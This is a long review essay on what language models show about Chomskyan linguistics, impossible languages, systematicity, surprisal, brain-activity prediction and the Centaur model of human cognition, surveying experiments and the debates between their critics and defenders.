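In Chomsky's example, "The man who is tall is happy" becomes "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child has to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause rather than the first one in the sentence, though either rule works for almost everything people say to small children.

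Linguists call Chomsky's argument from such cases the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out roughly like this:

1. A learner has to find the right rule, h₀, in a set of candidates H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and noisy, and it is compatible with most of the candidates.
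3. Children settle on h₀ anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this with only that speech to go on.
5. So children must have innate biases, specific to language, that guide them to h₀.

The claims about what children hear and learn are roughly right. By one count, sentences that could decide between the two rules make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children. A child who hears ten million words a year, in sentences averaging five words, could still hear up to 2,000 of them annually. Children also take time to settle on the rule. In a 1987 experiment, those between about three and four and a half got 38% of such questions right, and those between four and a half and six got 80%.

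Language models matter here because they are general-purpose learners. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on each of the nine grammatical contrasts that Yang and colleagues tested, three of which involve questions like the one about the tall man. This makes it very hard to defend the claim that no amount of data could teach such rules without innate grammar. A different test is needed for the more modest claim that children hear too little language to learn the rules that way.

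### From learning too little to learning too much

Generative linguists used to complain that statistical learners would learn too little. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. He argued that a statistical model would reject both because neither had ever occurred in English. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) cites a 2015 article, co-written by Chomsky, which said that statistical methods without built-in formal structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

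By March 2023, the complaint was that models learn too much. In a *New York Times* op-ed that month, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this view, a model would learn English no more readily than a language that no child could acquire, so its success with English would not help explain why human languages are the way they are.

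This argument is reasonable if its premise is true. Futrell and Mahowald compare it to the usual objection to Ptolemy's epicycles, which is that enough of them can reproduce any orbit, so a good fit explains nothing. But the premise is a claim about what networks learn, and the critics had hardly any evidence for it, citing one experimental paper from 2020 on an older kind of network.

The op-ed also predicted that a model might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Current models interpret the sentence correctly.

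### Teaching GPT-2 impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the premise in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). One of them, Christopher Potts, had once tried to show that GPT-3 was a party trick. They rewrote a corpus containing about as much English as a child is exposed to into twelve languages that they thought everyone would agree were impossible.

- **Shuffled languages** put the tokens of each sentence in a new order. In one, the order was random. In others it depended only on the sentence's length, so every nine-token sentence had the same scrambled order, or the scrambling stayed within blocks of three, five or ten tokens.
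- **Reversed languages** had a marker at a random place in each sentence. Either the whole sentence ran backwards or only the part after the marker did.
- **Counting languages** replaced the ending of a verb with a singular or plural marker that came four tokens, or four words, after the verb. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" got its plural marker after "bookshelf" in the version that counted words.

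For each language, the researchers trained five copies of the small version of GPT-2 from scratch. At intervals they measured each copy's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The learning curves separated after about 500 training steps. Random shuffling was hardest to learn, then shuffling by length, then shuffling in blocks, with small blocks easier than large ones. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages came much closer to an English-like control, and the counting languages were barely distinguishable from their own control. Because that difference was so small, Kallini and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to the marker itself. It was highest when the marker came right after the verb, as an English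 ending does. The models learned the counting rules too, but less well.

These results contradict the op-ed as written. They are weaker evidence against universal grammar, because Chomsky's theory isn't needed to explain why no community speaks randomly shuffled English. The counting languages are a better test of the theory, and the difference there was small.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, also found a flaw in that comparison. The marker was next to the verb in the control language but some distance away in the counting languages, so GPT-2 might simply prefer short distances. Linguists had noticed that human languages have many long-distance rules based on phrases but none based on counting. A fairer control would put the marker after the verb's whole object, however many words it contained.

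Other researchers then tested languages besides English, with mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than impossible versions of the same language, but that some real languages were harder for GPT-2 to learn than impossible versions of others. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that, contrary to the 2024 result, GPT-2 in most cases did not learn a real language better than its impossible versions.

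The networks had more difficulty with subtler changes than one might expect. For instance, languages that put the verb before the object overwhelmingly have prepositions. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) found that models often struggled with corpora that broke such patterns. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 trained on a small corpus learned English much more easily than a language whose negation rule depended on odd and even numbers, but with a larger corpus it learned both about equally easily. That experiment had only one training run per language, so I would not put much weight on it.

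*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and suggests that, across these studies, the languages hardest for networks to learn tend to be those that disrupt local patterns. This would make sense if networks learn best when words that predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. So networks have a bias that suits human language, but it does not separate possible from impossible languages in the same way linguists do.

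Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, who wrote the 2020 paper that the critics had cited, reject language models as models of human language. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they argue that a network that learns even some impossible languages is disqualified as a model of human learning, and that the languages that networks have difficulty learning are merely more complex or more random.

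People may themselves fail this standard. In a 2003 study, adults learned rules for an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as rules of real Italian. But brain scans showed that Broca's area responded differently to the two kinds of rule, so the adults may have treated the impossible rules as a puzzle. A toddler might be unable to learn them at all, but testing this would mean raising a child on impossible Italian, which nobody is going to do.

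### "Modern language models refute Chomsky"

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the opposite conclusion from the same systems. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), he argues that networks learned grammar by predicting text, without any of the methods that some linguists had called indispensable. He also considers a trained network itself a theory of language.

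Piantadosi explains this with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared. The physicist could write one equation that covers both possibilities,

F = α(1/r) + (1 − α)(1/r²),

and find the α that best fits the measurements. If it is close to 0, the inverse-square law wins. Fitting a parameter has then decided between two theories. Training a network, on this view, does the same with billions of parameters and a huge space of possible theories.

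Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict, and that airplanes tell us only so much about how birds fly. The physicist in the comparison knows what α means, but Piantadosi agrees that finding out what a network's parameters mean takes further scientific work. Until someone has done that work, the claim that "the theory is in there somewhere" is not yet an explanation.

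The linguist Roni Katzir replied by pointing to ChatGPT's errors. English allows "the book that Mary bought and John read", where "the book" is the object of both verbs, but not "the book that Mary bought and John read the newspaper", where it is the object of only the first. ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical sentence in a more complicated pair of this kind, and four earlier models had failed on the same rule. Katzir added that his conclusion would stand even if the next GPT got such sentences right, because it would have learned from far more text than a child hears. His argument therefore depends mainly on the amount of data rather than on the errors.

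Kodner and colleagues estimated that a child encounters at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Piantadosi had predicted that methods for training on small datasets would "inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues thought this too optimistic, because the field had always advanced by using more data.

Kodner and colleagues also denied that networks are blank slates. In one experiment, some types of network generalized from ambiguous examples by hierarchical structure and others by linear order, so each type must have had its own bias. Results in computational learning theory also support this view, since they show that no learner can acquire every possible language from a feasible amount of data. Piantadosi had suggested building biases into networks, and Kodner and colleagues asked what those biases would be if not a form of universal grammar.

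Every learner has biases, but a useful bias need not be specific to language. A preference for nearby words might help a network with music or computer code as well as with English. If any useful bias counts as universal grammar, then every successful learner has universal grammar, and no evidence about language could count against the idea.

Piantadosi's claim was also too broad. GPT-3's success shows that a network can learn grammar from a vast amount of text, but not that children learn it the same way. In the 2023 preprint, Piantadosi wrote that models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness in generative linguistics. The published abstract refers only to "strong claims", which is more defensible, though the title still uses the word "refute".

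### A child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a harder version. Kodner and colleagues objected that 100 million words is what a ten-year-old has heard, while children master much of English grammar by three or four. They also suspected that models could pass the usual grammar tests by exploiting accidental clues.

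Yang and colleagues designed their study with the first problem in mind. They trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, and also on 100 million. In the three smaller sets, they could remove every sentence that directly showed the rule in question. The networks then had to choose between sentences in four areas:

- **Questions** with two auxiliaries, like the one about the tall man.
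- **Reflexives**, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong.
- **Islands**, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "What did the girl see that he likes?" is fine, but "What did the girl see whether he likes?" is not.
- **"Wanna"**, which works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives the share of pairs in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, preferred the right sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

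| | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 (40 gigabytes of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

Ten times as much text did not help on the classic example. The networks remained close to guessing on questions that five-year-olds mostly get right. They also did worse than children on reflexives, where children reach 89% by about age six. The children had to speak or act out sentences, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap on questions.

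The modest claim therefore holds for this kind of learner, which does not learn the rule as a child does when given a child's share of text. But this does not show that what it lacks is innate syntax. Yang and colleagues gave some networks a bias towards grammatical structure by tying their attention to the way words depend on each other in a sentence. This improved general grammar scores and helped somewhat with questions and reflexives, but it did not consistently close the gap. Removing the direct examples made no consistent difference, which suggests that whatever the networks learned came from indirect evidence.

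The way a network learns also matters. In 2018, researchers trained networks to convert statements into questions and found that they adopted a rule based on word order. A later team used the same data but trained networks to predict text, and these generalized by sentence structure, as people do. A learner's goal can evidently do some of the work that linguists had assigned to innate grammar. (One oddity of Yang and colleagues' corpus is that a tenth of the smallest set consists of stories written by AI, which no toddler of the 1980s had the benefit of.)

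### Should researchers ask a model or measure it?

All these results depend on how researchers test a model's grammar. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked OpenAI's models directly whether various English sentences were grammatically correct. The models answered yes too often, accepting many ungrammatical sentences, and changed their answers when the questions were repeated. Jennifer Hu and colleagues, including Mahowald, then used the same sentences but compared the probabilities that models assigned to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of each. The models did well by this measure, and the gaps in probability tracked fine differences in people's judgments.

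Comparing the probabilities of sentences makes sense only if the sentences match closely. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are".

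*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) takes the point further by testing whether models give ungrammatical sentences distinctively low probabilities, as they should if probability revealed grammar. The models gave sentences with odd meanings probabilities that were at least as low. I think this shows that probability is not the same thing as grammaticality, which Chomsky said in 1957 and Hu's side accepts. It doesn't show that a model has no grammar, since people also stumble over sentences for reasons unrelated to grammar.

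Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also has a drawback, because speaking a language and describing it are different skills. A four-year-old who forms questions perfectly may be very bad at judging which sentences are grammatical. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives the example of a question that other researchers had put to models. If "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, is "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" grammatical? The two linguists weren't sure, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat.

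The probabilities a model assigns to sentences are better evidence of what it has learned about sentence structure than its answers to questions about grammar, though the answers better show whether someone can trust it as a grammar checker. Dentella and colleagues found a real weakness in the models of 2023, but it was narrower than a lack of grammar.

### Norm and Claudette have lunch

In a 2025 article, Futrell and Mahowald imagine a reunion between Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, an engineer who has built machines that talk. They want Norm to keep his theories and take an interest in her machines. In their view, linguistics is still needed because describing what a network has learned requires concepts like "subject" and "clause", but language models weaken an argument for universal grammar.

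That argument starts from the premise that many rules fit any set of examples, just as many curves pass through the same few points, so a learner needs some way to prefer one. Linguists and statisticians used to think a learner had to rule out most rules in advance, or it would memorize its examples and learn nothing general. Universal grammar seemed to supply this restriction and also to explain why human languages resemble each other. But researchers found that very large networks, which could memorize all their training data, often generalize better than smaller ones. Training favors simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones.

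Futrell and Mahowald call the idea that children have strict innate limits "still a viable hypothesis", but it no longer seems to be the only way to explain how learning is possible. They grant that networks need far more text than children do, but reply that nobody has built a system from formal linguistics that learns language as well as networks do.

The journal published about 25 commentaries on the article. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, analyze strings of words and need vast amounts of data. They contrasted the brain's 20 watts with reports that Google had ordered nuclear reactors for its data centers. Futrell and Mahowald replied that a small model of the sort linguists train at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity. More importantly, they argued, a system that learns from strings can still represent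 structure, just as children learn from sound waves but come to know about more than sound.

Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues raised what seems to me a more troublesome objection, that most of the evidence comes from English. They tested models from 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones, while the best model was right 57% of the time, though it had probably been trained on far more Icelandic than a child hears. Later models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in English extends to other languages.

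Other commentators accepted that models had learned grammar and asked whose theory deserved the credit. Tom McCoy suggested that networks might succeed by learning the structures that generative linguists describe. Chesi (2025), in an exchange in an Italian linguistics journal, goes further, saying that the models' success "strongly supports several key intuitions" of the generative tradition. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a connectionist from the 1980s could say of today's models "I knew it could work", while a generative linguist could hardly do so. Futrell and Mahowald would count it as a striking victory for the generative side if researchers found generative structures inside the networks. Looking for those structures would therefore test McCoy's suggestion, and Chesi's claim needs the same evidence before the models' success can count in its favor.

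In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Julie Kallini and Potts propose using the pattern of models' successes and failures on impossible languages to find out which biases help a learner, rather than treating these languages as a pass-or-fail test. This is a good use of the experiments whichever side is right about how children learn language.

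### Which predictions changed?

Chomsky and Bolhuis both co-wrote the 2015 article claiming that statistical methods could not make certain distinctions without built-in structure. That clear prediction has done badly. GPT-2 chose correctly in 95% of Yang and colleagues' pairs about islands, which test closely related restrictions. Calling something fundamentally impossible gives it perhaps a 1% chance of happening. If the rival view gave success a 60% chance, then by the arithmetic set out earlier, a theorist who was 80% confident in the impossibility claim should have dropped to about 6%. Chomsky and Bolhuis's later arguments, that models also learn impossible languages and use too much data, may be better, but they replace the old prediction, and readers should know that it failed.

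Chomsky can fairly say that he never expected engineering to settle questions about the mind. *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* (Hao, 2025) quotes his doubts from 1968 about the value of computational methods. If universal grammar is a theory of how children learn from little data, a chatbot trained on most of the internet hardly tests it. Anyone who holds this view doesn't need to revise it because ChatGPT writes good English, but also can't cite ChatGPT's mistakes as support. The op-ed takes this position and still uses ChatGPT's handling of the stubborn John sentence as support.

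Katzir, and Kodner and colleagues, have less to retract. In 2023 they accepted that the models were impressive and based their case on the amount of training data, and later evidence on that point has been fairly favorable to them. Chesi kept the theory but urged generative linguists to meet higher standards of formal and empirical rigor, which would change their practice if they did so. Hao thinks rigor has little to do with the crisis and blames the field's limited social ambitions.

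The clearest changes in prediction came from people who already worked with statistics. Futrell and Mahowald point out that even researchers sympathetic to statistical learning had doubted that neural networks would scale up, and that the progress since 2011 surprised virtually everyone. Piantadosi, who is also on the statistical side, is confident about what networks can learn from small datasets, but Yang and colleagues' results challenge this. A network with no special bias towards language that got 80% of two-auxiliary questions right after training on 30 million words would be strong evidence for him. The best transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on child-sized datasets are still nearer to 50%.

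## Language models as models of the human mind

Psychologists who used to ignore neural networks have changed their minds to different degrees, depending on what they use language models for. Some researchers use the models as tools, for instance to write test sentences, which requires no particular view of the mind. Others use them to predict human data, such as how long people look at each word of a sentence. A few propose them as theories that explain the data. *Language models and psychological sciences*, for example, credits the models with "the potential for explaining an unprecedented wide range of cognitive processes". Such claims about explanation conflict most directly with what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988.

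### A language with four sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that symbols and rules explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and that a neural network's basic design does not. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b could be people and R could be loving. A machine could handle this language perfectly with a list of the four sentences. But if everyone who speaks the language knows all four, the list does not explain why nobody knows just three. A symbolic analysis does, because anyone who has a, b and R has what they need for all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore denied only that a network's basic design would explain systematic behavior, not that a network could behave systematically.

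Better test scores can't refute this version of the argument, but it is weaker than it first appears. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede in a footnote that a symbolic system could allow some combinations and block others, such as aRb but not bRa. The rules would be more complicated and would need special justification, so symbols explain systematicity only "by default". Someone who favors networks could offer the same kind of explanation by showing that some natural training method normally makes networks systematic.

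Many people did take the argument as a reason to expect networks to fail. *Language and Thought* quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why such models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

### Jump, and jump twice

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake helped turn the argument into a test, then spent years trying to build a network that would pass it. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, to translate simple commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three steps. Their test, called SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words.

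When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. They then taught networks "jump" only by itself, along with every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network correctly interpreted only 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump", though anyone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should know what "jump twice" means. Accuracy rose only gradually as they added examples, reaching 38.3% with eight different combinations that included "jump" in the training data and 88.4% with 32. Oddly, one network correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

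*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concluded that these networks generalized by similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had conjectured. But Lake and Baroni had also suggested a remedy that did not require built-in symbols. A network trained on many small tasks with similar rules might learn to look for the rules.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that this had worked. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 sets of problems, each in a different invented language. The network saw some phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new ones. In the final test language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. They kept the network's parameters fixed during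 the test, so it had to work out the language from the examples it was given.

Twenty-five people got 80.7% of the answers exactly right. The network got 82.4% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities, and 100% when it always gave the most probable one. On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.27% of the answers wrong, while one trained with this kind of practice got 0.22% wrong. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training at about the human rate.

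They wrote that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but acknowledged that the network failed every SCAN command that needed a longer series of actions than it had practiced. Goodale and Mascarenhas then found failures on tasks much closer to the original test. They gave the network 100 random phrases in the test language and varied which words went with which colors. It got 51 phrases right every time and 25 wrong every time. On one phrase, it was right 62% of the time when the new color was green but only 16% when it was yellow. It could learn a word that meant repeating something two to eight times, the range it had practiced, but not one that meant repeating it nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give these problems to people, though it seems unlikely that people would do so much worse with yellow than with green. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*,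 likewise argue that such training works, if at all, only in a very narrow setup.

Lake and Baroni therefore declared success too early. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also go too far in concluding that current networks of a generic design do not behave systematically. Most of their evidence comes from one tiny network. For large models, they cite GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but by 2026 much stronger models were working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games.

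### Practice as an explanation

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, apply the same idea to three other old complaints: that networks forget old skills when learning new ones, need too many examples, and can't reason in steps. They argue that networks failed at these things partly because nobody had trained them to succeed. Ordinary text gives a language model some of the right practice, as when an author introduces a new term and then uses it in several combinations. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks with suitable practice could combine colors and animals in ways they had not seen in the examples. Like people, they did better when related examples were grouped rather than mixed with others.

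This suggests a different answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. People may think systematically because growing up gives them a great deal of practice at combining what they know. If so, the ability should develop gradually and have gaps where people have had little practice. If it follows instead from the symbolic form of thought, gaps should appear only where memory or attention fails. Irie and Lake cite evidence that preschool children, but not infants, can combine the effects of two operations they have seen, but brain maturation could explain this difference as well as practice could. They also know of no network that has learned these skills from anything like a child's experience.

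The 2023 network shows how systematicity might be explained without built-in symbols, though it does not refute the argument from systematicity. It also removes most of the reason to expect networks to fail. Anyone who expected failure for Carruthers's principled reasons should have become much less confident.

### Surprisal

Many psycholinguists use language models for something more modest, which is to estimate how predictable each word in a sentence is. They usually express this as surprisal, minus the logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

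surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Suppose a model is given "The children went outside to" and assigns the next word "play" a probability of 1/2 and "argue" a probability of 1/256. Surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability halves, so "play" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "argue" has 8. If each bit added four milliseconds to a word's reading time, people would spend 28 milliseconds longer on "argue" than on "play", other things being equal.

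John Hale proposed in 2001, long before large language models, that surprisal measures how hard a word is to process. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found in 2013 that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, even for very improbable words. The theory is that people find unexpected words harder, and the language model only supplies the probabilities. A linguist can therefore use GPT-2 to study reading without believing that GPT-2 reads as people do.

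For a while, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Then Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger versions of GPT-2 and similar models fit reading times worse than smaller ones, even though they predicted text better. In another study that year, they found that the fit was best after about two billion tokens of training, a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 2. The main reason seems to be that large models predict rare words too well. A model trained on most of the internet may assign a very high probability to an obscure general's surname, while an ordinary reader slows down at it.

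Surprisal also misses some of the difficulty people have with grammar. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". In a study published in 2024, Kuan-Jung Huang, Tal Linzen and colleagues tested similar sentences on 2,000 people. Readers slowed down far more than surprisal predicted. They may have had to work out the structure again, a process that a single probability for the next word does not describe.

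### Predicting brain activity

Researchers have also used language models to predict brain activity. They record people's brain activity as they read or listen to sentences, run the same sentences through a model, and fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the recordings. They then test the fit on sentences they did not use to find the weights.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted recordings of brain activity. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, which seemed to suggest that the brain's language areas do much the same thing.

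Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 why some of these scores were misleading. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign scans to the training and test sets at random, many test scans will have been taken within seconds of a training scan. With data split this way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Untrained networks had also scored surprisingly well in earlier studies, but the team found that sentence length and position accounted for this in one widely used dataset.

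Greta Tuckute and colleagues published a stronger test the same year. They used GPT-2 to choose new sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data they had not used before. The model evidently captured something about how those areas respond to language, but this does not show that it produces the response in the same way as the brain.

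A language model can also match the brain better while matching behavior worse. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a finding that larger models match brain responses better, at least before developers turn them into chatbots. But larger models predict reading times worse, so it makes little sense to say simply that a model becomes more or less humanlike as it grows.

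### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict human behavior with a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a written record of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

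Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by its average surprisal at people's actual choices, using natural logarithms. On people left out of its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to giving the choice a person made a typical probability of 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56, which corresponds to 57%, and the original Llama scored 0.58. Centaur did better than the specialized model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

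Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some new experiments. Its training data included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still did well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It did well when a two-option game gained a third option (0.42, compared with 0.98 for a specialized model; lower is better). It predicted answers to logic questions from law-school admission tests better than Llama did, though Binz and colleagues had left logical reasoning out of its training. They also reported that its activations matched people's brain activity better than Llama's did.

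Critics asked whether Centaur would behave like a person when it played on its own. Binz and colleagues had usually tested it by giving it all of a person's earlier choices and having it predict the next one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that a rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice can do fairly well on this kind of test, although a player who followed it would never switch. They had Centaur play a game on its own in which the better of two options changed halfway through. People notice the change and switch after several turns, but in some runs Centaur never switched. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play on its own in three experiments and found its overall results humanlike. But in one of those experiments, Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur did not change its strategy when it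 had more turns left.

O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics running other tests found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes the tests by Bowers and his colleagues. Their commentary, *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, adds that even a perfect imitation of people would not explain why they behave as they do.

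Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Not Even Wrong*. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could be trained on made-up data in which they did, and it would probably learn the pattern. If Centaur can fit either result, it doesn't explain why people remember short lists better. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers who infer humanlike thought from humanlike choices assume without argument that what a system does matters more than how it does it.

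Some critics suspected that Centaur mostly ignored the experiments and continued patterns in people's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this with eight smaller models trained on the same data. When they replaced what participants had seen and been told with phrases like "a shape" and "some points", the models' predictions fell below chance on average, so the models had evidently been using the content of the experiments. The study also found that a model with about a billion parameters or fewer could match Centaur on new people in familiar experiments, but larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments.

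Oh and Gobet defend the models against that charge but say they "are not theories of cognition". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's behavior is. If a theory predicts behavior much less well than that, it has missed something. For example, Binz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. By looking at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, the researchers found that people sometimes chose the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur,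 and a person can understand it.

In this example, the rule is the explanation, and Centaur was a tool for finding it. Later projects have mostly tried to improve the tool. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a data set with 208,021 participants, and the finding in its title is a reason for caution about using chatbots as stand-ins for people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) tries to predict a person's behavior in one task from their behavior in another. Psych-101 could not support that test because it does not follow the same people across experiments.

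### Symbols, programs and libraries

Thomas Griffiths, a co-author of the Centaur paper, had spent much of his career explaining thought as probabilistic inference, often over symbols and rules. He, Lake and three colleagues reconsidered the case for symbols in a 2025 paper, "Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?" They wrote that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly had been some of the best evidence that minds are symbolic, but concluded that this evidence is much weaker now that neural networks do similar things.

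They still found symbols useful for describing the problems that minds solve. Arithmetic defines the correct output of a calculator, however its circuits work. Similarly, a grammar might describe what a child has to learn even if no part of the child's brain contains the rules. This is a real change of view, since they say which argument has lost its force. The older theories also keep a role that does not depend on networks failing.

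Griffiths has also predicted a system's mistakes from the problem it was trained to solve. In the 2023 paper "Embers of Autoregression", Tom McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. They later found a weaker version of this effect in o1. Such predictions are more useful than a general claim that models don't really think, because they show researchers where to look for errors and could turn out to be wrong.

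Joshua Tenenbaum's group at MIT gives language models a smaller part in its theory. In "From Word Models to World Models" (2023), Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed that understanding a sentence involves translating it into a probabilistic program, which describes how a situation might have come about and how likely each possibility is. A language model translates the sentence, and separate software does the reasoning.

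One of their examples is a tug-of-war. In a simplified version, each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong player always beats a weak one, and players of equal strength each have an even chance. If Ann beats Bo, the program raises the probability that Ann is strong from 50% to 75%. If Bo has also beaten Cy, the program raises it to 83% without needing a separate rule about beating good players, because Bo is now more likely to be strong.

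Tenenbaum had long argued that people think with models of the world. This proposal keeps that theory but uses a neural network for a job that symbolic systems had always done badly. To establish it as a theory of the mind, its supporters still have to show that people reason with something like these programs. The proposal also depends on the language model to choose a sensible program, and much of the intelligence may lie in that choice.

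The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to treat language models as minds. In a 2022 newspaper column, before ChatGPT's release, she called them a "cultural technology", like writing, print and libraries. They help people learn from other people, and asking whether a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. Children, by contrast, explore the world and find out things nobody has told them.

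Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this difference in a 2023 paper. They asked how someone could draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which is associated with compasses but doesn't help, and a teapot, which has a round bottom that can be traced. On such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 76%. GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, so the experiment gave little reason to expect the gap to last. The paper's title says that children can do what models cannot "(yet)".

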